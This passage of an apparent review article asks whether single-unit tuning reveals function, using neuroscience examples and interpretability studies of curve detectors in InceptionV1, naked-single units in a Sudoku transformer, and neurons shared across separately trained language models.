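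The theorem also applies to grid cells from two modules, which satisfy its conditions unless the spatial frequency of one lattice is close to a whole-number multiple of the other's. In that case, a population could save energy by mixing the two lattices within single cells. Since real modules do not have this relationship, the theory explains why each module has its own cells.

The theorem has practical limits. Its conditions are sufficient, but Dorrell and colleagues have not proved that they are necessary. Checking them is often NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. The underlying analysis assumes more units than inputs, and a real network may not have reached the best solution.

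A more basic limit is that the theorem derives tuning from function, which is the reverse of the inference an experimenter wants to make. Even if every optimal network for a task has the same tuning curves, the optimal networks for a different task might have them too. For example, many units in the shape-from-shading network have the tuning expected of edge detectors, but detecting edges is not their role.

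### The defence of the single neuron

In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) make a broader case for studying single neurons. They argue that a few constraints, mainly non-negative firing and limited energy, narrow down the algorithms a brain can use and the ways its neurons can carry them out, so a neuron's tuning can help identify the algorithm.

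Their clearest example is a small network, first studied by Jarvis and colleagues, that sorts four points into two classes. Seen from above, the points form a square with each class at two opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the classes. The points also differ in height, with a gap of size Δ between the classes. When Δ is large, the network uses the difference in height and represents the points with two hidden units, but when Δ is small, it uses four hidden units, one for each point. Both versions can sort the points correctly, but the tuning of their units shows which method each uses.

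Jarvis and colleagues explain the change by how quickly the network learns each method. Whittington and Dorrell show that penalizing energy use produces the same change. Tuning is a good guide here because there are only two plausible methods, each with its own pattern of tuning, and an experimenter can test every input.

Their examples from neuroscience are harder to judge. Dopamine neurons signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected, and their activity led researchers to a theory of how the brain learns from reward. Two types of neuron in the striatum, one with D1 dopamine receptors and the other with D2, helped explain how the brain promotes some actions and holds back others. Simple and complex cells helped researchers understand image networks, and grid cells suggested path integration.

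Whittington and Dorrell also compare place cells with grid cells. Principal component analysis, a common way to summarise population activity, gives similar results for both, but the single cells are obviously different. This difference led researchers to separate theories, in which place cells support memory and grid cells supply a reusable map of space. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the comparison is slightly unfair, because other population analyses would also distinguish the two.

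In several of these cases, researchers had evidence besides tuning. D1 and D2 neurons belong to pathways with different outputs, for example, and part of the evidence about grid cells comes from disrupting them. These cases are therefore better evidence that tuning can suggest an algorithm than that it can establish one. Whittington and Dorrell call their own thesis "a long way from substantiated", and most of their argument concerns the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex. In vision, researchers often don't know the algorithm or even the task, and some neurons compute with the timing of their spikes, which a tuning curve averages away.

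### Curve detectors

In an artificial network, researchers can compare a unit's tuning with all its connections. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this in *Zoom In* (2020) for units in InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its early layers has a family of units that respond to curves, each preferring a different orientation. The paper gives seven kinds of evidence that these units detect curves.

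| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | Images designed to activate a unit strongly contain curves |
| Photographs | The strongest responses are to curves at the expected orientation |
| Drawings | The units respond to drawn curves on various backgrounds, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners |
| Rotated photographs | As an image turns, one unit stops responding and the next one starts |
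| Incoming weights | Earlier line and curve units connect to each unit in a pattern that would detect a curve |
| Outgoing weights | Later units that respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces receive input from the curve units |
| Hand-written weights | Units that the researchers built themselves respond much like the originals |

In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) examined a unit that could have been labelled a "clock detector", because many of the photographs that activated it most showed clocks. To find out which part of each image mattered, they multiplied the activity of every unit in the previous layer by its weight. This showed that the unit was responding to the curves in the images. In simple drawings, a curve alone could raise the unit's activity to 24 standard deviations above its average.

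Cammarata also sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the unit's activity. The images covered its whole range of activity, which avoids relying on top examples. When the unit responded strongly, the image nearly always contained a curve. But the unit was active for only 11% of image patches, usually weakly, and many of the weak responses were to patches with no obvious curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activity. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and some of the supposedly unrelated images did contain faint curves, but the unit could still have a minor second role.

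For *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group worked out from the weights how the network detects curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand. The new units responded much like the originals over a range of curve sizes and orientations, which is strong evidence that the researchers understood how the tuning arises. The evidence for how the network uses the curve units is weaker because it depends on the labels of later units, which researchers had also based partly on tuning.

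The known family of curve units was also incomplete. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes more curve detectors that researchers found only by applying sparse autoencoders to the network. Some neurons that had seemed impossible to interpret were helping to represent clear features. The network also has a polysemantic unit that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, so the success with curves doesn't extend to every unit.

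### Units that fill in a Sudoku

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, found a closer match between tuning and role in a network that solves Sudoku puzzles. A solved Sudoku fills a grid of 81 cells with no digit repeated in any row, column or three-by-three box. The network has the same basic design as a language model. It writes one placement at a time (a cell and its digit) and solves 97.5% of new puzzles. A cell is called a naked single if the digits already on the board rule out all but one candidate for it.

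Kniazev and Fijalkow searched the last layer for units that detect naked singles. For each unit and cell, they took the unit's mean activity when the cell had one candidate left and subtracted the unit's highest mean activity for any other number of candidates. Most differences were near zero, but 91 of the 3,456 units had a difference above 3 for one of the cells. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such unit and 10 had two. Some large differences would occur by chance among about 280,000 pairs of units and cells, but they would be very unlikely to cover every cell.

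The outgoing weights of each unit raise the logits of all nine digits in the unit's own cell by nearly the same amount, about 3 on average, and barely affect other cells. The units therefore make the network fill that cell next, but don't choose the digit. By the time they act, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8% of cases.

To test this, the researchers used 1,000 boards that each had two naked singles. They replaced the activity of the units for the cell that the network was about to fill with those units' average activity. The logit of the correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the other naked single rose by only 0.66. The ablation made the network more likely to fill the other cell because probabilities must sum to one, but it hardly changed the logit of that placement. Since both measurements came from the same board, general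 damage to the network can't explain the difference.

An experimenter who looked only for units tuned to the contents of cells would have missed much of how the rest of this network solves the puzzle. Simple classifiers applied to the activity in its middle layers could tell perfectly whether a digit was present in a row, column or box, but they identified the digit in a given cell only about 80% of the time. The naked-single units may also be unusually clear because the solver in the training data always filled naked singles before trying anything else.

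### Units that appear in separately trained models

If the task and the constraints on a network largely determine its tuning, networks that start from different random weights should develop some of the same units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five training runs and found that 1 to 5% of neurons were shared between runs.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues extended the comparison to different families of models in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026). They ran the same 10 million tokens through two language models and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. Two small Pythia models with 36,864 neurons each had only 97 such pairs before training and 3,156 afterwards. When they scrambled the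 tokens so that the two models' inputs no longer corresponded, trained models had about 20 to 100 pairs.

Zeroing 2,672 neurons in a Pythia model that had matches in GPT-2 hurt its text prediction much more than zeroing random selections of the same number of unmatched neurons from the same layers, which was tried five times. The shared neurons are therefore important as a group. The comparison neurons weren't chosen to have similar activity, so the shared neurons may have mattered more partly because they were more active. Zeroing them all at once also can't show whether each one does what its tuning suggests.

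In a separate test, Dravid and colleagues compared two neurons whose strongest examples were JavaScript code. Only one of the neurons was shared between models. The researchers used each neuron to pick out JavaScript functions from a collection in six programming languages, and scored the selections for accuracy and completeness, with 1 as a perfect score. The shared neuron scored 0.98. The other scored 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for a random selection, and also responded to other web languages, such as PHP. The result confirms that the shared neuron's tuning holds for new data, but it doesn't show how the model uses that neuron.

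Most neurons have no match in another model, especially in large models. A model with ten times as many neurons has only about three to five times as many matches. One recent image model, DINOv3, didn't show this steady growth, possibly because its training put extra constraints on its internal activity. A neuron without a match can still have an important role, since two models may divide the same work among their neurons differently.

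### What researchers can check in advance

The curve detectors, the Sudoku units and the shared neurons each have their own nonlinearity, so a rotation would change what the network can compute. In an artificial network, researchers can check for this nonlinearity from the design before they measure anything. It is necessary but not sufficient for tuning to reveal a unit's role, because the polysemantic unit for cats and cars has the same kind of nonlinearity.

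Researchers can also test whether a unit's tuning holds across varied inputs and over its whole range of activity, and whether separately trained networks contain a similar unit. Recordings can show whether each unit is sometimes active alone. If every unit is, the tuning curves would be unique among networks with the same pattern of similarities. This will rarely be true of every unit in a large population, and the more general conditions for uniqueness are hard to check. These tests require no intervention, but they show only that a unit is a good candidate for the role its tuning suggests.

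The Sudoku case is the most convincing because the units are in the last layer, and every output stands for a known digit in a known cell. The curve detectors are several layers from the output, so their role is less certain.

These successes also can't show how often tuning is a reliable guide, because researchers are more likely to study and publish results on units that make sense. To estimate how often it is, they would have to choose tuned units at random, predict from each curve what removing the unit should and shouldn't change, and count how many predictions are right.
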